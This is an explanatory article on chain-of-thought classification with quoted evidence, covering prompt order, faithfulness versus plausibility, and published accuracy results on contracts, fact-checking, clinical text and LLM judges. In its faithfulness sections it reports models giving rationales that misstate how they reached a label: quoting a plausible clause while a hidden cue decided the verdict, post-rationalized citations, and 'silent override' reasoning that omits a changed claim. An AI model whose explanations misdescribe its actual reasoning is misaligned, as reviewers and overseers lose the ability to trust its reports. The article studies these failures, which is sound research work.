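# Chain-of-Thought Classification with Cited Evidence: Accuracy, Grounding and Faithfulness

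## What does it mean to cite evidence before giving a verdict?

In chain-of-thought classification with cited evidence, a large language model sorts texts into categories. For each text, the model writes out some reasoning, quotes the passages that bear on the decision, and only then names a category, called the *label*. A label that expresses a judgment, such as "safe" or "contradicted", is also called a *verdict*. The *rationale* is the reasoning, quotations or both that the model gives to support the label.

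A reviewer who receives only the label "contradicted" for a forty-page agreement has to trust it or read the whole agreement. If the model also quotes a passage, the reviewer can find it in the agreement and check whether it supports the label. It is much harder to tell whether the passage influenced the model's choice of label.

### How a language model gives a label

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one of them (often the most probable), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program repeats this step several hundred times to produce a three-paragraph answer.

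Classification uses the same procedure. An older text classifier returns a score for each category, whereas a language model writes its choice in words. The user supplies a *prompt*, the text that the model continues, containing the document, the permitted labels and an instruction to choose one. The label that the model then generates is its classification. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has written, so an instruction to reason first can change which label the model generates.

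### Chain-of-thought prompting

By 2021 large language models could learn simple tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but this *few-shot prompting* worked poorly on problems that take several steps. Some researchers had trained models to write the steps out. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how Nye and colleagues had models record intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for programs. Such training needs many written-out solutions, which are expensive to produce.

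Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large enough model would write out its steps, with no extra training, if the handful of examples in its prompt did the same. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues added the steps before it: two cans hold six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the standard examples, but after the worked ones it did the subtraction, then the addition, and got 9. Wei and colleagues called such a series of intermediate steps a *chain of thought*. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the largest models' scores. Small models gained nothing,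 since they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They ran the model twice. It first continued from that sentence and produced some reasoning. They then appended the reasoning to the question, along with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the rest. An OpenAI model of the time solved 10.4% of GSM8K with neither examples nor the added sentence, 15.6% with eight examples without reasoning, 40.7% with the sentence alone, and 48.7% with eight worked examples.

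These early results come mostly from arithmetic and symbol puzzles. On problems that need only one step, Wei and colleagues saw very small gains or losses. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the instruction that Kojima and colleagues used lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Reading a contract may be as much like answering a commonsense question as solving a word problem, so the benefit for classification needs separate evidence.

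Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which by default produce a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer.

### One contract, two prompts

Suppose a hypothetical non-disclosure agreement has two relevant clauses. Clause 6 requires the recipient to destroy confidential information when the agreement ends. Clause 7 lets the recipient keep an archival copy. The correct verdict on the hypothesis "All copies must be destroyed" is "contradicted", because the recipient may keep one copy.

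The task comes from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), which collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and had annotators check each against 17 fixed hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they chose one of three labels (the contract entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it) and marked the sentences or list items that decided the label. The two prompts below are simpler wordings of a pair published in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta et al., 2026), which measured how well models recover the marked passages.

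A *verdict-only prompt* is an instruction to give the label and nothing else:

```
CONTRACT
6. When this Agreement ends, the Recipient shall destroy all
   Confidential Information in its possession.
7. Notwithstanding clause 6, the Recipient may retain one archival
   copy of the Confidential Information for use in resolving disputes.

HYPOTHESIS
All copies must be destroyed.

TASK
Decide how the contract bears on the hypothesis. Choose one label:
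entailed, contradicted, not mentioned.

OUTPUT
Give the label and nothing else.
```

A model might return:

```
contradicted
```

An *evidence-first prompt* is an instruction to give reasoning and quotations from the input before the label:

```
CONTRACT
6. When this Agreement ends, the Recipient shall destroy all
   Confidential Information in its possession.
7. Notwithstanding clause 6, the Recipient may retain one archival
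   copy of the Confidential Information for use in resolving disputes.

HYPOTHESIS
All copies must be destroyed.

TASK
Decide how the contract bears on the hypothesis. Choose one label:
entailed, contradicted, not mentioned.

OUTPUT
Fill in three fields, in this order.
Reasoning: work through the relevant clauses step by step.
Evidence: copy, word for word, the sentence or sentences that settle
the matter. Leave this empty if the label is "not mentioned".
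Label: one of the three labels.
```

The output might then be:

```
Reasoning: Clause 6 sets a general duty to destroy confidential
information when the agreement ends. Clause 7 makes an exception and
allows the recipient to keep one archival copy. If one copy may
remain, there is no duty to destroy all of them.
Evidence: "Notwithstanding clause 6, the Recipient may retain one
archival copy of the Confidential Information for use in resolving
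disputes."
Label: contradicted
```

A model that stops reading at clause 6 will answer "entailed", and it can support that wrong verdict with an accurate quotation. Koreeda and Manning call this pattern negation by exception, where a qualification reverses a general rule, sometimes pages later. On hypotheses prone to this, their best system averaged 85% accuracy for contracts without such a distant exception and 45% for contracts with one, weighting the more common and rarer labels equally.

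The order of the fields matters, and it varies between published prompts. Nayakanti and colleagues instruct the model to reason step by step first, but their answer block then puts the verdict before the quotations. The version above puts the quotations first so that they can affect the label. However, Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* that the visible order of the fields does not reveal the order in which a reasoning model decided on their contents.

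### Marked passages before language models

Quoting evidence for a label is an older practice than chain-of-thought prompting. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators highlight the words that supported their labels and used the highlights to improve a sentiment classifier, according to *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced a hate-speech dataset with its own highlights. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the fact-checking dataset *FEVER* by having annotators label 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and record the sentences that supported or refuted them. Their baseline system labeled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked proper support.

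Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asked annotators to highlight the decisive words in a pair of sentences and then use them to explain the label. They also tested both orders of output on the small neural networks of the time. A network that predicted the label first got 83.96% of labels right, and 34.68% of the explanations they checked by hand were correct. When a similar network generated the explanation first and a second network predicted the label from that explanation alone, label accuracy fell to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets with human-marked passages into one format. They scored how well a model's chosen passages matched the annotators' separately from how much the model relied on those passages, which they tested by deleting them. By 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović,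 in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets of human explanations, which took the form of highlights, free text or structured statements.

### Where people use it now

Document review is the clearest example. Many organizations check filings against checklists or insurance-style claims against policies, and Nayakanti and colleagues observe that they often keep only the verdict. A model that also returns passages could restore part of the missing record.

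In content safety, the texts to classify are posts or chatbot replies. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a model to mark training conversations in which the assistant refused, warned or steered away from harm. They prompted the model to give two or three sentences of justification, then a confidence level, then a label of 0 or 1.

That classifier is also an example of an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or classifies the output of other systems. In a common judge prompt, which *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces, the judge receives two answers to one question and must write a short comparison before giving the letter of the winner. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) receives a claim from a clinical answer and the guideline passage cited for it, and must decide whether the passage supports the claim. Its instructions include "reason before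 you judge".

Zahraei and colleagues also published a judge prompt that requires a key quotation. They had models reason about and then summarize a document containing a claim that the models' training disposed them to reject. A judge then sorted each chain of thought into one of seven categories. One category covers neutral reasoning that ends in an accurate summary. Another, "silent override", covers reasoning that never mentions changing the claim even though the summary changes it. The judge had to return a record with the category, its confidence, a one-sentence summary of the reasoning and a "key_quote" field for a "short verbatim quote from reasoning that best shows the classification". They classified 5,640 chains this way. The category comes first in the record and the quotation last, so the judge wrote its label before the quotation. Quoting therefore could not have improved the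 label, though a reader can still use the quotation to check it.

### What its advocates claim

Supporters of the method make claims about accuracy, groundedness and explainability, and people often run them together.

The accuracy claim, extrapolated from results on word problems, is that a model that reasons before it labels should be right more often. In the example, a model that has to answer at once may rely on "destroy all" in clause 6, while one that works through both clauses has a better chance of noticing the exception.

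*Groundedness* is the degree to which the given text supports what the model states. Requiring the model to quote that text is meant to leave it less room to invent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of draft rulings in Polish procurement appeals, makes this argument about legal work, where models tended to cite irrelevant or even non-existent provisions. The study therefore limited the justification to provisions and facts already extracted from the file.

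Two measures help to test this. The *verbatim rate* is the share of quotations that appear word for word in the source. *Span F1* compares the passages a model cites with those human annotators marked. It combines precision *P*, the share of cited passages that annotators also marked, with recall *R*, the share of marked passages that the model cited:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If annotators marked only clause 7 and the model cites clauses 6 and 7, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. If the model instead quotes only clause 6, word for word, its verbatim rate is perfect but its F1 is zero.

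Explainability is the claim that the rationale shows why the model chose its label. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but they wrote that it suggests only how the model *might* have reached an answer. They considered it an open question how to fully explain the computation behind the answer.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

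Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and the explainability claim depends on this distinction. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, so the quotation of clause 7 is plausible if a lawyer who reads it agrees that it settles the matter. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, so the quotation is faithful if clause 7 led the model to "contradicted".

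A rationale can be plausible but unfaithful without any visible sign. Suppose the prompt had also contained a note that a senior partner expects the answer "contradicted", and that the model would have answered "entailed" without it. The note is a *cue*, a feature of the prompt that should not affect the label. A rationale that quotes clause 7 but omits the note would satisfy the lawyer and misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a criminal court judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, worse than an obviously poor one.

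Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody can measure faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Anyone who understood the model well enough to rate them would not need the explanations, so the ratings measure plausibility. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the label changes, or train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects what the model's internal activations encode. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests in every case, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and will differ from it on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks, rather than whether it is faithful. Researchers still use both this graded view and the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

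Similarly, a citation can be correct without being faithful. It is *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model also relied on that passage to reach the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the document must be among those the model received, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or knew it from training and then looked for a match.

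In *post-rationalization*, a model reaches an answer on grounds other than those it gives, then looks for reasons or citations that fit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe systems that give the right answer and cite a source they did not use. In the contract example, clause 7 is a correct citation for "contradicted" because it permits a copy to survive, but it is a faithful citation only if the verdict depended on it. A model trained on thousands of such agreements might answer "contradicted" because they usually allow an archival copy, and then find and quote clause 7.

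How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. A lawyer who needs to know whether this recipient may keep a copy can read clause 7, however the model reached its answer. A firm that plans to run the same prompt on ten thousand contracts needs the model to use the text of each one, because a model that answers based on what contracts usually say will get the unusual contract wrong.

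## How does text written before the label change the label?

The reasoning and quotations a model writes before its label can make a given label more or less likely, because the label depends on them as well as on the prompt.

### An average over rationales

Let *x* be the input (document and instructions), *z* a rationale and *y* a label. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes direct classification as picking the label with the highest probability given the input, *p*(*y* | *x*). A model that reasons first samples a rationale from *p*(*z* | *x*), then a label from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the label depends on both the input and the sampled rationale.

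The probability of one rationale followed by one label is the product of the two:

*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Many rationales can lead to the same label. Adding up the products over all of them gives the overall probability of that label:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over every rationale *z*

This is a weighted average. In the contract example, suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of quoting clause 7, which allows the archival copy, and a 0.3 chance of quoting clause 6, the general duty to destroy. Suppose also that it gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.95 after quoting clause 7 and 0.20 after quoting clause 6.

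0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725

Over many runs, the model returns "contradicted" 72.5% of the time, but a program that records the label's probability in a single run will record either 0.95 or 0.20. Treating 0.95 as the model's confidence about the contract ignores the 0.3 chance that it would have quoted the other clause. Turning off random sampling, so that the model always takes the most probable token, only hides the problem, because in this simplified case the model would then quote clause 7 every time and the recorded probability would always be 0.95.

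The 0.725 applies to the reasoning procedure. A verdict-only prompt has different instructions and no rationale, so it has its own label distribution, which might give "contradicted" a probability of 0.4 or 0.9. The effect of reasoning depends on which rationales the model tends to write and how far each one shifts the label probabilities, so the formula doesn't imply that reasoning helps.

Asking a model for evidence can change many of its labels. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model that names a cell's type from a text description of the cell. Two prompts were identical except that one had a line asking for the genes that supported the answer. Adding the line changed the wording of the label for 30.5% of 2,000 cells and the cell type itself for 18.2%, and accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

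Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory of when intermediate steps should help. They treat each step as a small classification problem and argue that the error in choosing among *N* options grows in proportion to *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of dimensions along which inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones, whose errors add up. If *d* = 4, for example, choosing directly among 100 answers produces 10 units of error, while two successive choices among 10 produce about 6.3. With only four answers, replacing the direct choice with two successive choices between two options raises the error from 2 units to about 2.8.

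By this argument, reasoning should hurt when there are few possible answers, as in most labeling tasks, but the calculation assumes that every chain ends in a different answer. In a contract, many different quotations lead to the same label, and the hard part may be finding the right clause among hundreds of sentences. So we can't tell from the theory whether reasoning helps with three-way labels.

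### Sampling several rationales and voting

The label from a single run can depend on which rationale the model happened to write, so an obvious remedy is to sample several. *Self-consistency*, which Guo and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues, samples several independent rationales, each with its own label, and returns the most common label. Guo and colleagues call this "Monte Carlo marginalization", meaning that it estimates the sum above by random sampling.

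In the example, each run returns "contradicted" with probability 0.725. If all the remaining runs return "entailed", a majority vote over five runs returns "contradicted" about 87% of the time, and this probability approaches 100% as the number of runs grows.

Voting makes the right label less likely when the model usually quotes the wrong clause. If the chances are swapped so that the model quotes clause 6 with probability 0.7, the average probability of "contradicted" drops to 0.425. A vote of five then returns the correct label only about 36% of the time, less often than a single run. Adding more votes reduces random variation but doesn't correct the model's tendency to overlook the exception.

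The vote also doesn't determine which rationale to show the reader. With the original numbers, about 8% of the runs that end in "contradicted" quote clause 6 (0.060 out of 0.725). If the program displays a random rationale from the winning side, roughly one reader in twelve will get the right label with a quotation that supports the opposite one. The compute required also rises in proportion to the number of runs.

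### Explaining before or after the label

In *explain-then-label*, the model samples the rationale *z* and then the label *y*. In *label-then-explain*, it samples the label from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then the rationale from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). An ordinary language model doesn't revise earlier tokens, so a rationale written after the label is influenced by the label but cannot have influenced it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that a model made to explain a wrong label wrote redundant, chaotic rationales that misread the text.

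The same applies to structured output. Programs often request an answer in JSON, a format made of named fields. The model normally writes those fields from top to bottom, so a template with "label" above "evidence" is label-then-explain. Singh pointed out that with a reasoning model, the order of the fields doesn't show when the model chose the label. Some designs enforce the order more strictly by collecting the evidence in a separate turn.

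A rationale written before the label can influence the label, but doesn't always. If the model gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.95 whichever clause it quotes, the quotation makes no difference. This could happen because the input has, in effect, already determined the label before the model starts writing.

Asking for an explanation after the label can still change the label, because the request changes the prompt. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave models 432 yes-or-no logic questions about geometric figures. They first told the models to answer only yes or no, then tested them with an added instruction to give the rationale after the answer. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 61.2% for Llama 2 7B and fell from 65.3% to 56.5% for Phi-3-mini, although neither model had written any rationale when it answered.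 A fair test of order therefore has to include a request for an explanation in both conditions and change only where the explanation appears.

A label can also be read from the probabilities of the model's first token, without a rationale, which takes less compute because the model generates nothing. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this on LLM judges comparing two responses. Three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict from the first token in those cases mostly returned whichever response came first. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for verdicts read after the judge had finished writing. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would usually miss the problem.

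Villuri and colleagues also found that judges sometimes gave one letter first and then reasoned to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs. The later reasoning doesn't change the first letter, so the output contains two verdicts and the program needs a rule for which one counts.

### Experiments that swap the order

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) reports the closest test of quoted evidence. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a label and supporting quotations in JSON, both with the label first and with the quotations first, on 300 items from each of five datasets. The tasks were judging answers to questions about a paragraph (MultiRC), checking scientific claims against abstracts (SciFact), spotting personal attacks (WikiAttack), comparing treatments in medical articles (Evidence Inference) and checking health claims (HealthFC).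 The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | GPT-4, evidence first | GPT-4, label first | Gemini, evidence first | Gemini, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 86.1 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| SciFact | 83.3 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| WikiAttack | 74.3 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 88.8 | 87.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| HealthFC | 78.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 did significantly better on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it gave the label before quoting evidence. Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset. Elbakian and Carton say in their introduction that the order does not matter, which matches Gemini's results better than GPT-4's. GPT-4's one gain from quoting first, on Evidence Inference, is uncertain. Its score of 88.8% is 159 correct labels out of 179, and excludes another 121 outputs that contained no valid quotation.

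On fact-checking, the order of the verdict and justification changed scores by amounts small enough to be noise. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave models 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence and had them write a short justification either before or after the verdict. In single runs, putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. Qwen3 was in its reasoning mode, so it could work through the evidence before writing either part.

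Devasier mainly studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in positions across the whole output over many steps instead of writing from left to right. It filled in the verdict within the first few steps in both orders. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was filled in, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model had often reached the right verdict early but changed it as errors built up in the justification.

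He also replaced the justification directly, which is stronger evidence that the text can change the verdict. He forced LLaDA to justify wrong verdicts, masked giveaway words such as "true" and "unsupported", and had it choose a verdict based on the masked text. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the justifications were written by human annotators. One justification invented a September date, and the model then rejected the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after her confirmation on October 26, 2020.

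Order has had larger effects on tasks with images. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions fixed and swapped only the answer and explanation fields. One task was to decide whether a picture entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B reached a label F1 of 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA 1.5 7B did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4. After fine-tuning on explanations in both orders, the gaps shrank to 1.0 and 2.9 points, both in favor of answering first.

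In another test by Liang and colleagues, Qwen matched a caption to one of two images. When it gave its explanation first, its accuracy was 71.5% if the first image was correct and 55.5% if the second was. When it gave its answer first, the figures were 42.5% and 82.5%. Average accuracy was almost the same (63.5% and 62.5%), but Qwen favored the first image when it explained first and the second when it answered first. Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning. That inference is doubtful, because the orders would also agree if the explanation had no influence on the answer.

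Some of the apparent harm from explaining first comes from outputs that don't end in a usable answer. On the logic questions, Llama 2 7B scored 21.8% with the rationale first and 61.2% with it last, but about a fifth of its rationale-first outputs never ended in a yes or no, and Raganato and colleagues counted those as wrong. They report that most models still did much worse with the rationale first after accounting for this. Some of the larger models did better with the rationale first, including GPT-4 (74.9% against 72.9%) and Qwen1.5 32B (59.3% against 54.3%).

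Reasoning can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one it was asked. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model judged a statement about an image correctly when it answered first but incorrectly when it reasoned first, although it recognized the relevant details both times. In one case, its reasoning turned to whether a food was typical of a cuisine, when the task was only to say whether the food was in the picture. These cases don't show how common the failure is.

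*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) adapted a judge prompt that had asked for an explanation before a score from 0 to 2. Moving the score to the front brought closer agreement with human raters and cut the necessary output from about 150 tokens to 10. The paper gives no agreement figures for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The judge rated fluency, toxicity, relevance to an instruction and the presence of a concept in short passages, where a first impression may be enough. The result may not hold for a document such as a contract, where an exception can appear several pages later.

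Most of the models in these comparisons are small or several generations old. For a new classifier, it makes sense to test both orders on labeled examples and count malformed outputs as well as wrong labels.

### Written evidence and silent checks

Telling a model to consider the evidence differs from requiring it to write the evidence down. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used an "evidence-first" rubric with five LLM judges. Each judge had to check factual support and compliance with instructions "internally" before choosing between two responses. It then returned a single token, A or B.

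In the notation above, this rubric changes *x* and adds no *z*. The instruction may change how the judge processes the responses, but the judge produces no quotation that could affect the label or that a reader could check. Ba and colleagues used the rubric to test how stable the judges' preferences were, and they don't report whether it made verdicts more accurate.

The evidence a model writes also depends on its instructions. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared outputs that put the cited passages before the explanation with outputs that put them after it. The two sets of passages had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 (the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either). The paper attributes this overlap to the prompt, which the model has read in full before it writes any field. Moving the evidence to the top may therefore have little effect on which passages the model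 quotes, even where it changes the label.

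## Does reasoning first make the label more accurate?

Reasoning before labeling helps most on tasks that involve calculation or several inferences. On many ordinary labeling tasks it makes little difference, and on some it lowers accuracy. When false alarms must be kept rare, reasoning can also make a classifier miss more of what it is meant to catch, even if it raises overall accuracy.

### Early results outside arithmetic

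*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) pooled published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering, then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning first improved accuracy substantially on mathematics and other symbolic problems, but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the two methods were almost equally accurate unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, which a dedicated solver program did better than the models.

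This suggests that most text labels should gain little. But exam questions differ from documents, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Seven strategies on five labeling tasks

Guo and colleagues tested nine models, four small and five large, on classification. The tasks were sorting news into four topics and questions into six types, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and spotting irony and sarcasm in two sets of tweets. They compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning, including plain chain of thought, a vote over several chains, a longer chain of up to 2,048 tokens, and a search over a tree of partial chains. They ran every combination five times.

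The table shows macro-F1 scores for the large models, averaged over the five datasets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Direct answer | Plain chain | Vote | Long chain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +5.0 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
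| Kimi K2 | 79.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | +0.1 | +1.9 | −1.0 | −5.3 |

Guo and colleagues report a typical gain of 1% to 3% on large models from a plain chain of thought or a vote. But in their detailed results, the plain chain gains only about 0.5 points on average, and all of that comes from DeepSeek. The other four models lost an average of 0.3 points.

Long chains did better, with an average gain of 1.9 points. The gain averaged 3.8 points on irony and sarcasm and 0.6 on the other three datasets. An ironic tweet's intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, so labeling it may take an extra inference. For example, a plain chain correctly changed the label of "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" from "non-ironic" to "ironic".

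Small models varied much more. On sarcasm, a plain chain raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 32.0% to 53.0% and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Qwen's direct answers were less accurate than guessing between the two labels, so its gain looks less impressive. On question types, all four small models did worse with a plain chain.

Some of these losses may come from labeling conventions that a model can't work out by reasoning. The dataset labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human". In one of the published examples, a direct answer gave that label, while a chain of thought led to "description", a reasonable reading of the question. A few labeled examples in the prompt can show the convention. On news topics, four examples raised Qwen3-8B's direct score from 78.3 to 86.0, above the 83.9 it reached with a chain of thought and no examples. On question types, however, examples lowered its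 direct score by 3.5 points.

Token use depends on the strategy and the model. GPT-5.2 used about twice as many tokens with a plain chain as with direct answers, 3.7 times as many with a long chain, and 13 times as many with a vote. Kimi K2's direct answers were very short, so on news topics its plain chain used about 14 times as many tokens and its tree search well over 100 times as many. Of the four strategies, only the long chain looks worth considering for GPT-5.2 on these tasks, and it gained less than two points.

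The texts in these datasets average between 7 and 38 words, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that require searching a long document, such as finding a distant exception in a contract.

### Clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. One prompt asked for the answer alone and the other for step-by-step reasoning first. With the reasoning prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The drop also appeared with four other pairs of prompts, tested on four models.

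These scores average label accuracy with measures of how well a model extracts facts, answers questions and writes summaries, so they don't isolate classification. Malformed output may also explain part of the drop, since one of the later analyses kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time.

In Wu and colleagues' study, the reasoning prompt cost the strongest models about as many points as the rest. The paper concludes that the prompt harms stronger models less, but it measures each loss as a percentage of the model's own score without reasoning. With the models sorted into five groups by that score, the average loss ranged from 5.8% in the strongest group to 9.9% in the weakest. Weak models start from low scores, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage for them. In points, the losses in the model-by-model results average 2.4 to 2.6 in each of the four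 stronger groups and just under 2 in the weakest.

To study length, they sorted each model's answers by the number of words in the reasoning and compared the two prompts on the same items. The accuracy loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest. Using the same items for both prompts rules out the simplest explanation, that longer chains occur on harder items. Length still may not cause the errors, because a model might write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

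The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Wrong answers more often followed reasoning that contained numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. Both patterns fit the idea that reasoning does harm when it drifts from the text. But they are correlations, so they don't show that making a model stick to the text would fix its answers.

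Wu and colleagues then used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning of four models on two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting death. It looked for invented or medically false claims (hallucination), missing facts (omission), and reasoning that broke off or didn't support the answer (incompleteness).

| Problem found | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or false claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
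| Missing facts | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Unfinished or insufficient reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

One recurring error was treating a patient's past condition as current. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the problems that o3 had flagged. That figure doesn't cover problems that o3 missed, so the true rates could be higher.

### When intermediate steps should help

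*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) offers a theory of why the benefit varies so much. It treats a task as a chain of *T* steps, each moving from one state to the next, such as from one running total to another, by a rule with some randomness. The model sees solved examples and must infer the most likely final state for a new case. Direct examples show only the start and end states, while chain-of-thought examples also show every state in between. The theory assumes that the model counts what it has seen and picks the most frequent outcome.

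The number of examples it needs depends on the *margin*, the gap in probability between the most likely outcome and the runner-up. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. Suppose there are two possible states and each step reaches the right one with probability 0.8. The margin for one step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After two steps, the final state is right if both steps went right or if two errors canceled out:

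0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The margin for the whole chain is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 for a single step. Learning from the endpoints alone therefore takes about (0.6 / 0.36)² ≈ 2.8 times as many observations as learning a single step.

Chain-of-thought examples have a further advantage if every step follows the same rule, because an example with *T* steps then provides *T* observations of that rule. The number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. If each step follows a different rule, the model has to learn every rule separately, so there is no such saving and direct examples can be the better choice.

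Wang and colleagues tested this on two-step number puzzles, on modular addition (where the total wraps around like the hours on a clock), and on questions about the largest cities in the largest US states. In the geography test, either both steps ranked places by the same measure, such as population, or one step used population and the other used area. Showing the steps helped more when both steps followed the same rule.

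The theory fits the early results well. A word problem often repeats similar operations, so worked steps reinforce each other. Choosing a news topic may take only one step, so there is nothing to break up. Checking a contract takes several steps, but they differ from one another. The model has to find the general duty, look for an exception and compare both with the hypothesis, so the theory would predict a smaller benefit than in arithmetic.

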